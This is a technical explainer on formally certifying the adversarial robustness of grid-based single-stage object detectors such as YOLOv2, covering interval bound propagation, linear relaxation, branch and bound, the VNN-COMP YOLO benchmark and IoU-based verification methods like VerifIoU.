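# Provable robustness for grid-based single-stage object detectors

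## How a grid detector produces boxes, and how classifiers are certified

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "car" or "runway" and a score. Single-stage detectors do this in one pass through a neural network. They divide the image into a grid and compute where boxes might lie and what they might contain for every cell at once. The best-known families are YOLO ("You Only Look Once") and SSD ("Single Shot MultiBox Detector"). Like other vision networks, these detectors are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the output wrong. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a runway on which a YOLOv3 detector draws a box that fits the runway well, with an overlap score of 0.89 out of 1. On a perturbed copy, the overlap score is 0.11.

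A robustness certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set, the perturbation set, can cause such a failure. A search for bad inputs does not provide this proof, because it can miss them. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They attacked an image of an "eight" with 200 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, and restarted it ten times from random points. The network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found an image that the network classified as a "two".

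Researchers worked out certificates for image classifiers first, and most attempts on detectors reuse that machinery.

### The margin certificate

A classifier turns an image x into one raw score per class, z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an image whose true class is y. The classifier is robust at x₀ if, for every image x in the perturbation set and every wrong class k,

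z_y(x) − z_k(x) > 0.

The difference on the left is the margin of the true class over class k. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce certification to checking whether the smallest margin over all perturbed images and all wrong classes is positive. Computing that minimum exactly is NP-hard, so verifiers usually compute a provable lower bound instead. If the bound is positive, the prediction is certified as robust. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because a real counterexample may exist or the bound may be loose.

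The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a verifier as sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. A sound but incomplete verifier raises false alarms but misses no violations.

### Interval bound propagation, by hand

The cheapest lower bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network from one layer to the next. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and its radius (half its width):

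new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

Here |W| is the matrix of the absolute values of the weights. The same rule covers convolutions because they are also linear. The usual nonlinear step, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the input's lower and upper limits gives the output's lower and upper limits. The same holds for sigmoid and tanh.

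*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to compute by hand, in which a toy network steers a drone away from an intruder. Its inputs are the intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x + y), and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The steering angle is safe if it is at most 20.

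The input centres are 5 and 3 and the radii 1 and 2. For the neuron 2x + 3y, the new centre is 2·5 + 3·3 = 19 and the new radius is 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, so its value lies between 11 and 27. For x + y, the centre is 8 and the radius is 3, so its value lies between 5 and 11. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output has centre 19 − 8 = 11 and radius 8 + 3 = 11. IBP therefore bounds the steering angle between 0 and 22, and the proof fails.

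Yet the network cannot output 22. One neuron would have to output 27, which requires x = 6 and y = 5, and the other would have to output 5, which requires x = 4 and y = 1. Both neurons take the same x and y, but interval arithmetic does not account for this. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls intervals "non-relational" for this reason. For example, the tightest interval description of the line x = y, with x between 0 and 1, is the whole unit square.

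Wang and colleagues tighten the bound in two ways. The first is to carry formulas forward instead of numbers. The output is then (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16 and satisfies the property with a margin. The second is to split the range of y in half and run plain IBP on each half. The output lies between 2 and 16 for y between 1 and 3, and between 6 and 20 for y between 3 and 5. The combined range is 2 to 20, which only just satisfies the property. Carrying formulas forward is the idea behind linear relaxation, and splitting the input range is a simple form of branch and bound. Linear relaxation and branch and bound are the two standard ways to make a verifier more precise.

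Classifiers lose precision in the same way at the last layer. Suppose the scores of two classes are 2x + 3y and x + y. Bounding them separately gives ranges of 11 to 27 and 5 to 11, so the margin could be as low as zero. Bounding their difference, x + 2y, directly gives a margin of at least 6. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the subtraction of the two scores into the final linear layer before they compute any bound.

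IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so it can be used at every step of training, which lets the network adapt to the method. On an ordinary network the IBP bounds are often useless, but Gowal and colleagues got tight bounds by training networks with a penalty on the worst-case scores. On MNIST, the handwritten-digit set, they reduced the verified error (the share of test images without a certificate) from 19.32% to 8.05% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On small colour photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, the verified error was still 67.96%. Eight years later, Kaulen and colleagues report that the best certified training methods still use IBP, and that the resulting networks generally do far worse on clean images than conventionally trained ones.

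### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

In the steering example, both ReLUs received only positive inputs, so they left the formulas unchanged. A neuron whose input can have either sign is called unstable. Its output is no longer a linear formula in x and y, so Wang and colleagues used plain numbers instead.

CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps the formulas by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line runs from zero at l to u at u, with the equation u(z − l)/(u − l). For the lower line, αz will do with any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. At each neuron it substitutes the upper or the lower line, according to the sign of the weight in front of it, until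 the output sits between two linear functions of the input image. The minimum of a linear function a·x + d over all images within distance ε of x₀ has a closed form,

a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a if ε limits each pixel, and the Euclidean length of a if ε limits the Euclidean distance. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

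Linear bounds can be tighter than IBP without being exact, as f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows for x between −1 and 2. The true maximum of f is 1. IBP bounds the first term above by 2 and the second below by 0, so its upper bound on f is 2. Linear bounds give f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1), where α is the slope of the lower line for the second term. Over the whole range, this gives an upper bound of 2 when α is 0 or 1, and 4/3 when α = 2/3, which is the lowest any slope can give. Because the bound depends on the slope, current verifiers optimise the slope by gradient ascent.

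To close the gap, split on the sign of x. If x is negative, both ReLUs output zero and f = 0. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is simply x, and the line with slope 1 for the other term gives f ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. The bound is now exact. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers, which looked quite different from one another, were all instances of this procedure, branch and bound:

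1. Bound the quantity of interest over the current region.
2. If the bound proves the property there, discard the region.
3. If a concrete input in the region violates the property, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise split the region, either along an input or by fixing the sign of an unstable neuron, and start again on each part.

Once the signs of all unstable neurons are fixed, the network is linear and the bound is exact, so the procedure is complete. But it may take too long to be practical, because N unstable neurons can produce 2^N regions in the worst case (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*). Better bounds help because they let the procedure discard regions early.

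The dominant approach combines linear bounds with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which does this with optimised bounds on graphics processors, took first place among thirteen tools in the 2026 round of the annual verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition specifies each property by describing its counterexamples, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so unsound tools do badly.

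Computer arithmetic is a weakness even for sound verifiers, because most verification algorithms reason about real numbers while the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary may appear or vanish depending on how the software executes the network.

### When the output is a number

A detector's box coordinates are numbers rather than classes, so requiring exactly the same output as before is too strict, and the certificate needs a tolerance Δ. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, treats the simplest such case, a network that outputs the horizontal position, in pixels, of the centre of the car's lane. If the verifier proves that the output lies between L and U, the network is robust when L ≥ label − Δ and U ≤ label + Δ. With a label of 640 and a tolerance of 10, an interval from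 633 to 648 certifies robustness, while one from 633 to 652 is inconclusive.

The tolerance is chosen to suit the application. Cheng derives it either from a contract between a car maker and its supplier or from the noise in the labels. In preliminary trials, two attempts to mark the lane centre on the same 1280-pixel-wide image often differed by 10 pixels. Cheng also applies the perturbation to the features at an inner layer of the network, not to the pixels. This leaves fewer layers between the perturbation and the output, which keeps the bounds tighter, but users cannot tell directly from the guarantee how much the pixel values may change.

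Tools were slow to support such outputs. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), which describes a network that outputs x and y coordinates, reports that α,β-CROWN was unsuitable for regression without modification. The obstacle is more in the software than in the mathematics. An output violates the tolerance if it is below label − Δ or above label + Δ. Both conditions are linear inequalities, and Bunel and colleagues had already shown how to turn any such combination of inequalities into extra layers at the end of the network.

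### One image through YOLOv2

YOLOv2, introduced in *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), is old by the standards of the field, but its output format is simple and several certification efforts use the model. Its convolutional layers shrink a 416 × 416 pixel image by a factor of 32, called the stride, to a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Redmon and Farhadi wanted an odd number of cells per side so that one cell would sit in the middle, where large objects tend to be.

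Every cell comes with the same five anchors, which are preset box shapes. Redmon and Farhadi found them by clustering the boxes in the training data, and the five fit real objects as well on average as nine hand-picked shapes. For each anchor in each cell, the network outputs

- four offsets, which shift and rescale the anchor,
- one number for the confidence that the box contains an object,
- one score per class, 20 in the case of the Pascal VOC dataset.

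That makes 25 numbers per anchor and 125 per cell. For the whole image there are 845 candidate boxes and 21,125 numbers.

During training, the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it, a rule that goes back to the original YOLO paper, *You Only Look Once* (2015). The confidence is meant to estimate the probability that there is an object, multiplied by the box's overlap with that object. The class scores estimate the probability of each class, given that there is an object.

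Decoding turns the offsets into a box. Let the cell be in column c_x and row c_y, counted from zero, let the anchor be a_w cells wide and a_h cells high, and let s be the stride. Then

centre x = (σ(o_x) + c_x) · s

centre y = (σ(o_y) + c_y) · s

width = a_w · exp(o_w) · s

height = a_h · exp(o_h) · s

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It keeps the centre of the box inside its own cell. An earlier formula without this restriction let any anchor land anywhere in the image, and training was unstable. The raw confidence number also passes through a sigmoid.

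For the cell in column 6 and row 4, with an anchor 3 cells wide and 2 high and all offsets zero, the box's centre lies at 6.5 · 32 = 208 pixels across and 4.5 · 32 = 144 down, since σ(0) = 0.5. The box is 96 pixels wide and 64 high, so it runs from 160 to 256 across and from 112 to 176 down. Raising o_w to 0.5 increases the width by 62 pixels, to 158, while lowering it to −0.5 reduces the width by only 38 pixels, to 58.

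Other detectors use variants of these formulas. According to Brückner and colleagues, SSD applies no sigmoid to the centre offset, so the centre moves in proportion to the offset. The YOLOv3 version they study replaces the exponential with (2σ(o))², which limits a box to four times the width and height of its anchor. It also predicts on grids of several sizes.

### Overlap, threshold and suppression

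Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box runs from 176 to 272 pixels across and from 112 to 176 down, so it is the same size as the decoded box above but 16 pixels further right. The shared region is 80 × 64 = 5,120 square pixels. Each box has an area of 6,144, so together they cover 6,144 + 6,144 − 5,120 = 7,168, and the IoU is 5,120/7,168, or about 0.71. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A common convention counts a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

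Most of the 845 candidates are background, and several usually cover the same object. Two filters remove the extra boxes. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes them in a form that fits most detectors. First, a threshold discards every low-scoring box. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then takes the highest-scoring remaining box, outputs it, deletes all others that overlap it strongly, and repeats until no boxes remain. Many detectors apply NMS to each class separately.

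Suppose one candidate matches the true object exactly and has a score of 0.80, while the decoded box from the example has a score of 0.75. Their IoU of 0.71 is above a suppression limit of 0.5, so NMS keeps only the exact box. If a perturbation lowers the exact box's score to 0.74 and changes nothing else, the decoded box ranks first and NMS deletes the exact box instead. The output then shifts 16 pixels to the left, although no candidate has moved.

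### The perturbation sets

A certificate is only as strong as the set it covers. Six kinds of set recur in work on detectors.

| Set | What may change | Free parameters in a 416 × 416 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise limit (ℓ∞) | every pixel value, each by at most ε | 519,168 |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | every pixel value, with the root of the summed squares at most ε | 519,168 |
| Brightness | one amount, added to all pixels | 1 |
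| Contrast | one factor, which multiplies all pixels | 1 |
| Blur | the strength, and sometimes the shape, of an averaging filter | usually 1 to 4 |
| Patch | all pixels in a small region, without limit | every value in the region, plus its position |

The same ε allows very different changes in different rows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixelwise limit of one grey level (1/255) allows a Euclidean distance of up to 2.8 in an image of this size. A Euclidean radius of 0.36, which Chiang and colleagues use in their illustrations, amounts to about an eighth of a grey level if the change is spread evenly, though an attacker may also concentrate it on a few pixels. Different methods also suit different sets. The survey *SoK* (2020) found that only randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and certifies a statistic of the outputs, worked on networks of ImageNet size, and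 that it offered nothing useful there against pixelwise attacks. Bound propagation handled pixelwise limits, but only on smaller networks. It has since been used on larger ones, such as the VGG-16 network and the vision transformer in the 2026 competition.

The sets of brightness and contrast changes are much smaller than the set of pixelwise changes. A brightness change of at most ε shifts every pixel by the same amount, so a pixelwise certificate for ε covers it, but a brightness certificate doesn't cover every pixelwise change. A verifier has to use this restriction to benefit from it. For example, if a neuron subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, pixelwise changes of at most ε can move its value by up to 2ε, while a brightness change cancels out. To use this, the verifier adds a linear layer in front of the network, with the brightness shift as its only input, and propagates bounds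 from there. With a single input, it can also split the input range during branch and bound, which is infeasible with half a million inputs.

Simple blur fits the same scheme. In *DeepCert* (2021), each blurred pixel is a weighted sum of its neighbours. Real camera optics are more complicated. For a wildfire detector, *veriFIRE* (2026) had a blur model from the manufacturer, but it used operations that verifiers do not support. The paper therefore trains a second network with four parameters to imitate the blur model and places it in front of the detector. It treats the imitation error as negligible compared with sensor noise, but the proofs strictly apply to the imitation, not to the manufacturer's model.

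Certifying robustness to patches requires different arguments, because an attacker who controls a region of the image can set its pixels to anything. Interval bounds that start with the full range from black to white soon become too wide to prove anything. Patches are also a practical threat. Chiang and colleagues cite printed patches that deceive person detectors, clothing that hides its wearer, and a patch that causes errors without touching the objects.

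### Where detection departs from classification

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper on defending detectors. Much of the difficulty of defending them comes from four features of the pipeline.

The most obvious difference between certifying a detector and certifying a classifier is the number of outputs. A classifier with 20 classes needs 19 positive margins, but a YOLOv2 detector has 845 candidate boxes, any of which might become the final detection for some image in the perturbation set. Bounds on a single cell are therefore not enough to determine what the detector reports.

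The decoding step also couples the box parameters. The left edge of a box is its centre minus half its width, and the right edge is its centre plus half its width. Suppose that the offsets allow a centre between 200 and 216 and a width between 90 and 102. The left edge then lies between 149 and 171 and the right edge between 245 and 267. Treating the edges as independent would allow boxes from 74 to 118 pixels wide, although the network can only produce widths between 90 and 102. The same problem arises in the steering example, but here decoding also applies an exponential and a sigmoid. Brückner and colleagues avoid the problem by inverting the decoding formulas.

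The IoU is also difficult to bound as a function of the box. If the decoded box from the example stays centred at 208 and widens from 58 pixels to 158, its IoU with the true box rises from 0.61 to 0.75 at a width of 128, then falls back to 0.61, with kinks at widths of 64 and 128. The curve is neither convex nor concave, and the IoU formula contains maxima, minima and a division, each of which needs its own relaxation. Bounding the IoU over a set of boxes therefore requires a separate method.

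Finally, whether a box survives NMS depends on its own score, the scores of the boxes around it and how much they overlap. A perturbation can change all of these at once. With 845 candidates, there are 356,590 pairs. Brückner and colleagues consider only images with one object, where a verifier only has to determine which candidates could have the highest score. With several objects, it must also track the order in which boxes are eliminated.

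## Certifying the raw output grid: the YOLO benchmark of the verification competition

The most direct way to certify a detector is to leave out decoding and suppression and prove something about the raw numbers in the grid. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, has had a YOLO benchmark of this kind since 2023. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, credit it to the developers of α,β-CROWN, who modified YOLOv2. Their network takes a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels and outputs an array of 125 × 13 × 13 numbers. The grid has 169 cells, with five boxes per cell and 25 numbers per box, so the network produces as many candidate boxes (845) and output numbers (21,125) as the full model. Its input is smaller, with 8,112 numbers instead of 519,168, and each cell covers 4 × 4 pixels instead of 32 × 32.

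The developers replaced the backbone, the layers that extract features from the image, with a much smaller one. This leaves fewer layers in which bounds can widen and fewer unstable neurons to split. They also used adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed by an attack, and added an ℓ1 penalty to the training loss. Such a penalty usually sums the absolute values of the weights, and IBP multiplies its radii by these same values. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5, −0.5 and 1 turns three input radii of 0.1 into an output radius of 0.2. If the penalty drives the first two weights to zero, the output radius is 0.1.

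### The property as a formula

In the description by Kaulen and colleagues, the property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object, with a confidence above a preset threshold, whatever the perturbation. To write this as a formula, let c be the object's class and τ the threshold. Let conf_b(x) be the confidence of box b on image x, and s_b,k(x) its score for class k. Box b is good on x if

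conf_b(x) > τ, and s_b,c(x) > s_b,k(x) for each of the 19 other classes k.

The property is that, for every image x in the perturbation set,

box 1 is good on x, or box 2 is good on x, or … or box 845 is good on x.

The description mentions no condition on the box's position or size. Under a literal reading, a detector passes even if it reports the dog in the wrong corner of the image. A detector that reported dogs in all 169 cells for every image would pass every instance that contains a dog.

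A crude constraint on position would be easy to add, since a tolerance on each of the four offsets takes eight more linear inequalities. For example, if the width offset stays within 0.1 of its original value, the decoded width stays between e^(−0.1) and e^(0.1) times its original value, a change of at most about a tenth. Requiring a minimum IoU is harder.

### Checking a single box

Suppose a verifier has shown that the raw confidence number of a box lies between 0.2 and 1.4. The sigmoid is increasing, so the confidence lies between σ(0.2) = 0.55 and σ(1.4) = 0.80. Applying the sigmoid does not loosen the bounds, and the verifier can skip it, because for a confidence threshold τ, σ(o) > τ holds exactly when the raw number o > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to raw thresholds of 0 and 0.41. The bounds therefore prove that the box's confidence exceeds 0.5, but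 not whether it exceeds 0.6.

YOLOv2 turns the class scores into probabilities with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all 20 exponentials. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can compare the raw scores instead of bounding the probabilities, which would be awkward. As with a classifier, bounding the differences between scores is tighter than bounding each score separately, because the last layer of YOLOv2 computes all the numbers in a cell from the same features. Each box therefore has 20 conditions, 19 on score differences and one on its confidence.

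### One box for every image, or a box for each image

The formula above lets the good box change from image to image. A stricter property names one box in advance and requires it to be good throughout. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two properties are

fixed box: ∃b ∀x, b is good on x

changing box: ∀x ∃b, b is good on x.

If a single box meets all its conditions across the whole range of perturbations, then some box meets them at every perturbation, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose an object lies on the border between two cells and the perturbation has a single parameter t, between −1 and 1. A box's margin is the smallest amount by which it meets any of its 20 conditions, so a negative margin means that it fails at least one. If the margin is 0.2 + t for the left box and 0.2 − t for the right one, at least one of the two margins is always 0.2 or more, so the detector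 never misses the object. But neither box meets its conditions across the whole range, because each margin falls to −0.8 at one end.

The competition's wording fits either property, but the stricter one, which fixes the box, is easier to check. A fixed box fails if any of its 20 conditions fails, and the verifier can rule out these failures one at a time. A counterexample to the changing-box property must make every box fail at once, and each box can fail in 20 ways. The competition's format represents counterexamples as a list of alternatives, each a combination of inequalities. One box needs 20 alternatives, the five boxes of one cell need 20⁵ = 3.2 million, and all 845 boxes need a number of alternatives that has 1,100 digits. The usual solution is to append layers to the network that take the minimum over the conditions of each box and then the maximum over the boxes, so that the final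 output is positive exactly when some box is good.

With plain IBP, the weaker property brings no benefit. The IBP lower limit for a maximum is the largest of the individual lower limits, so it is positive only if one fixed box already passes. In the example it is −0.8. Linear relaxation can do better because it keeps track of t. The larger of the two margins equals

(0.2 − t) + ReLU(2t),

and the ReLU is never below the line α · 2t for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 1/2 the t cancels, and the lower bound is 0.2, which is the true minimum.

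A certificate for one named box also gives some information about position. YOLOv2's decoding keeps the centre of a box inside its own cell, so in this network the certificate locates the centre to within 4 pixels. It does not constrain the box's size. If any of the 845 boxes can satisfy the certificate, it gives no information about position.

### Missed objects and false detections

Both properties rule out a missed object, which takes only one good box. The verifier can start with the most confident box and stop at the first success. NMS does not undo the result if the detector applies it to each class separately. It may delete the certified box, but only in favour of a higher-scoring box of the same class, so the output still contains a detection of the right class, though perhaps in a different place.

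Ruling out false detections requires a bound on every cell. For every image in the set, each box that doesn't belong to a real object must keep its confidence at or below the threshold. Both quantifiers are universal, so their order doesn't matter and the property splits into up to 845 separate checks. Each check needs only an upper bound on one number, but if any check fails, the property remains unproven. If each check succeeded with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, all 845 would succeed on about one image in 5,000. At 99.9%, they would all succeed on 43% of images. Real checks are not independent, since neighbouring cells depend on many of the same pixels, but the example shows why the proof needs very tight bounds on background cells. The competition's property does not cover false detections.

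### Results

Each tool runs on rented machines of equal cost. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 72 instances of the YOLO benchmark with a total time limit of six hours, an average of five minutes per instance. The table gives each tool's number of proofs from *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and from the 2025 round, which also had 72 instances.

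| Tool | Main technique | Proofs in 2023 | Proofs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | star sets, with a statistical option | 0, and 41 wrong answers | 71 |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound | 63 | 61 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning, as in logic solvers | no entry | 52 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 41 | 40 |

No tool found a counterexample in either year. In 2025, α,β-CROWN left 11 instances undecided. Its count and PyRAT's barely changed between the two years, though the organisers may have used different images each time.

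PyRAT and NNV propagate a whole set of inputs through the network and check where the outputs lie. PyRAT uses zonotopes, whose points are a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example with two boxes, the pair of margins is (0.2, 0.2) + t · (1, −1). This is a line segment that never enters the region where both margins are negative, whereas the interval description is a square that does. NNV's star sets also allow linear constraints between the coefficients. NNV can split a star at every unstable ReLU to get an exact result, or enclose the result in a larger star to save time.

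α,β-CROWN's 61 proofs are a safer figure than NNV's 71. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV also has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that samples inputs and gives only probabilistic guarantees. They do not say which mode produced the YOLO result. On another benchmark that year, with 200 classification instances from the CIFAR-100 image set, NNV reported 190 proofs, 19 of which turned out to be wrong when the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples. Such errors are detected only if some tool finds a counterexample, and no tool found one on the YOLO benchmark.

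Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report gives the perturbation size or the confidence threshold. The success rate therefore shows the tools' progress on this benchmark but provides little evidence of how robust the detector is.

In 2026 the benchmark entered the main part of the competition, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points over the 24 benchmarks in that part. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279. These totals cover all 24 benchmarks, so they do not show how many YOLO instances either tool proved.

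Two other detector benchmarks suggest what decides whether verification succeeds. The first, cctsdb_yolo, is named after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset and has two networks of about 100,000 parameters. The competition reports don't describe its property, but they list two free inputs. The perturbation must therefore have two parameters rather than vary every pixel independently, and a verifier can split a two-dimensional input range very finely. In 2025 both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT settled all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists times of about 7.7 seconds per instance for one tool.

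The second comes from Collins Aerospace and is much closer to a detector that someone might use. It is a YOLO network for maritime search and rescue, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million free inputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each found counterexamples to all six instances. The property was false each time, so tighter bounds would not have helped. A network without robust training may have no robustness to certify at the chosen perturbation size.

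### Adding the overlap to the network

In *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024) include the position of the box in the property they verify. They consider attacks that change an object's class, attacks that move its box until the IoU with the true box falls below a threshold, and attacks that make objects vanish or appear. Counting detections is not enough for the last kind, because one missed object and one false detection leave the total unchanged.

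Their verifier is α,β-CROWN, and they try two ways of using it. One takes the detector's output as it is and adapts the query. The other computes the IoU in extra layers at the end of the network, so that the verifier can propagate bounds through them like any others. Let the true box have left edge x_g and width w_g, and the predicted box left edge x_d and width w_d. The width of the overlap is

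max(0, min(x_g + w_g, x_d + w_d) − max(x_g, x_d)),

and the height follows the same pattern. Their product is the overlap area A. The union area U is the sum of the two box areas minus A. To avoid a division, the condition that the IoU exceeds a threshold λ becomes

A − λU > 0.

Raviv and colleagues call this constraint linear, and it is linear in the two areas. But each area is the product of a width and a height that can both vary, so the verifier must still relax these products as well as the maxima and minima.

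Precision is lost even when only the horizontal direction varies. The true box from the earlier IoU example runs from 176 to 272 pixels across and is 64 pixels high. If the predicted box matches it vertically and has a left edge between 156 and 164 and a width between 92 and 100, the worst case is a left edge of 156 and a width of 92. The overlap is then 72 pixels wide and the union 116, so the IoU is 0.62.

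Interval arithmetic also finds that the overlap is at least 72 pixels wide. For the union, it adds the true width of 96 to the largest predicted width of 100 and subtracts the smallest overlap of 72, which gives 124 and a lower bound of 0.58 on the IoU. With a threshold of 0.6, the property is true but the proof fails, because the bound combines an overlap that requires a predicted width of 92 with a box area that requires a width of 100. Linear relaxation and splitting can remove some of this error, and VerifIoU, the subject of the next section, computes the exact bound for such a range of boxes.

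Images with several objects need another layer that matches predictions to true boxes. Raviv and colleagues compute ReLU(A − λU) for each pair, which is positive only if the pair overlaps enough. To show that at least one pair matches, they require the sum over all pairs to be at least 0. As printed, this condition is always true because a ReLU is never negative, so the sum has to be strictly greater than 0 instead.

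Showing that every object has exactly one match requires a variable for each pair that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The verifier cannot handle the jump from 0 to 1, so the paper replaces it with a steep sigmoid. The paper notes that this makes the verification incomplete, but it can also make the verification unsound. For example, three near misses with sigmoid values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 1, the same total as one real match. A steeper sigmoid makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out.

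The first approach, without extra layers, produced no proofs. Raviv and colleagues applied it to a YOLOv5 model with 46 million parameters and 80 classes, using COCO photographs shrunk to 64 × 48 pixels to fit into memory. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the verifier found images on which the detector still recognised the object but drew a box with an IoU below 0.5. Every other run timed out. The paper's conclusion refers to proving the robustness of YOLOv5, but its results for that model are all counterexamples or timeouts.

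The second approach did yield proofs, on a small network from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues with Airbus. One version finds and classifies a handwritten digit in a 90 × 90 image, and another finds a runway in a 256 × 256 image. In the examples shown, the verifier proved robustness for changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel and found counterexamples at 0.01. The paper reports the same pattern for all images in both datasets but gives no table of certified rates or running times. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level. An 8-bit image file cannot store so small a change, so the original is the only 8-bit image in the perturbation set. The proof covers rounding errors in later processing, but not visible noise.

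Critics can fairly call these toy networks. Even the competition's detector, which Brückner and colleagues later reused as a test network for IoUCert, works on images only 52 pixels wide. It is harder to judge from these results whether maxima, minima and divisions make the bounds too loose. The competition's property contains no IoU, yet α,β-CROWN still left 11 of 72 instances unresolved, so much of the difficulty lies in the network. Raviv and colleagues credit the extra layers with making proofs possible, but they changed the network along with the method. Their experiments therefore do not show whether the layers would have helped on YOLOv5, or whether the small network would have been just as easy to verify without them.

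## Bounding the overlap with the true box: VerifIoU

Raviv and colleagues built the IoU into the network and used a general-purpose verifier to relax the maxima, minima and products in the IoU formula. VerifIoU, a method from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, keeps the IoU outside the network. A standard verifier first bounds the four coordinates of the predicted box. A separate calculation then finds the lowest possible IoU between the true box and any box within those bounds.

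Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues introduced the method as IBP IoU in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), then published it as VerifIoU at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in 2025. Rossetti's blog post *VerifIoU* (2026) summarises the method, with the same two steps and the same two ways of bounding the IoU.

### The set of possible boxes

Let the predicted box have left edge z₀, top edge z₁, right edge z₂ and bottom edge z₃, and let g₀ to g₃ be the same edges of the true box. For each edge zᵢ, the verifier supplies a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ that hold for every image in the perturbation set. VerifIoU can use any tool that produces such intervals, so it benefits from improvements in ordinary bound propagation. The detection is robust at a threshold t if every box within the four intervals has an IoU of at least t with the true box.

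Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 pixels in both directions, and the verifier has shown that the left and top edges of the predicted box lie between 0 and 1 and the right and bottom edges between 9 and 10. Each predicted edge is then 0 to 1 pixel inside its true position.

### The naive bound

The simpler of the two bounds, which Cohen and colleagues call Vanilla IoU, applies interval arithmetic to each part of the IoU formula. Let A be the area of the predicted box, G the area of the true box and I the area they share. The predicted box is smallest when its left and top edges are as large as possible and its right and bottom edges as small as possible:

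A_low = (l₂ − u₀) · (l₃ − u₁)

A_high = (u₂ − l₀) · (u₃ − l₁)

The shared region begins at the larger of the two left edges and ends at the smaller of the two right edges. Its limits are therefore

I_low = (min(l₂, g₂) − max(u₀, g₀)) · (min(l₃, g₃) − max(u₁, g₁))

I_high = (min(u₂, g₂) − max(l₀, g₀)) · (min(u₃, g₃) − max(l₁, g₁)),

with 0 in place of any negative width or height. The union is A + G − I. A difference is largest when the subtracted number is smallest, so the union is at most A_high + G − I_low. A quotient of positive numbers is smallest when the numerator is smallest and the denominator largest, which gives

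IoU ≥ I_low / (A_high + G − I_low)

IoU ≤ I_high / (A_low + G − I_high).

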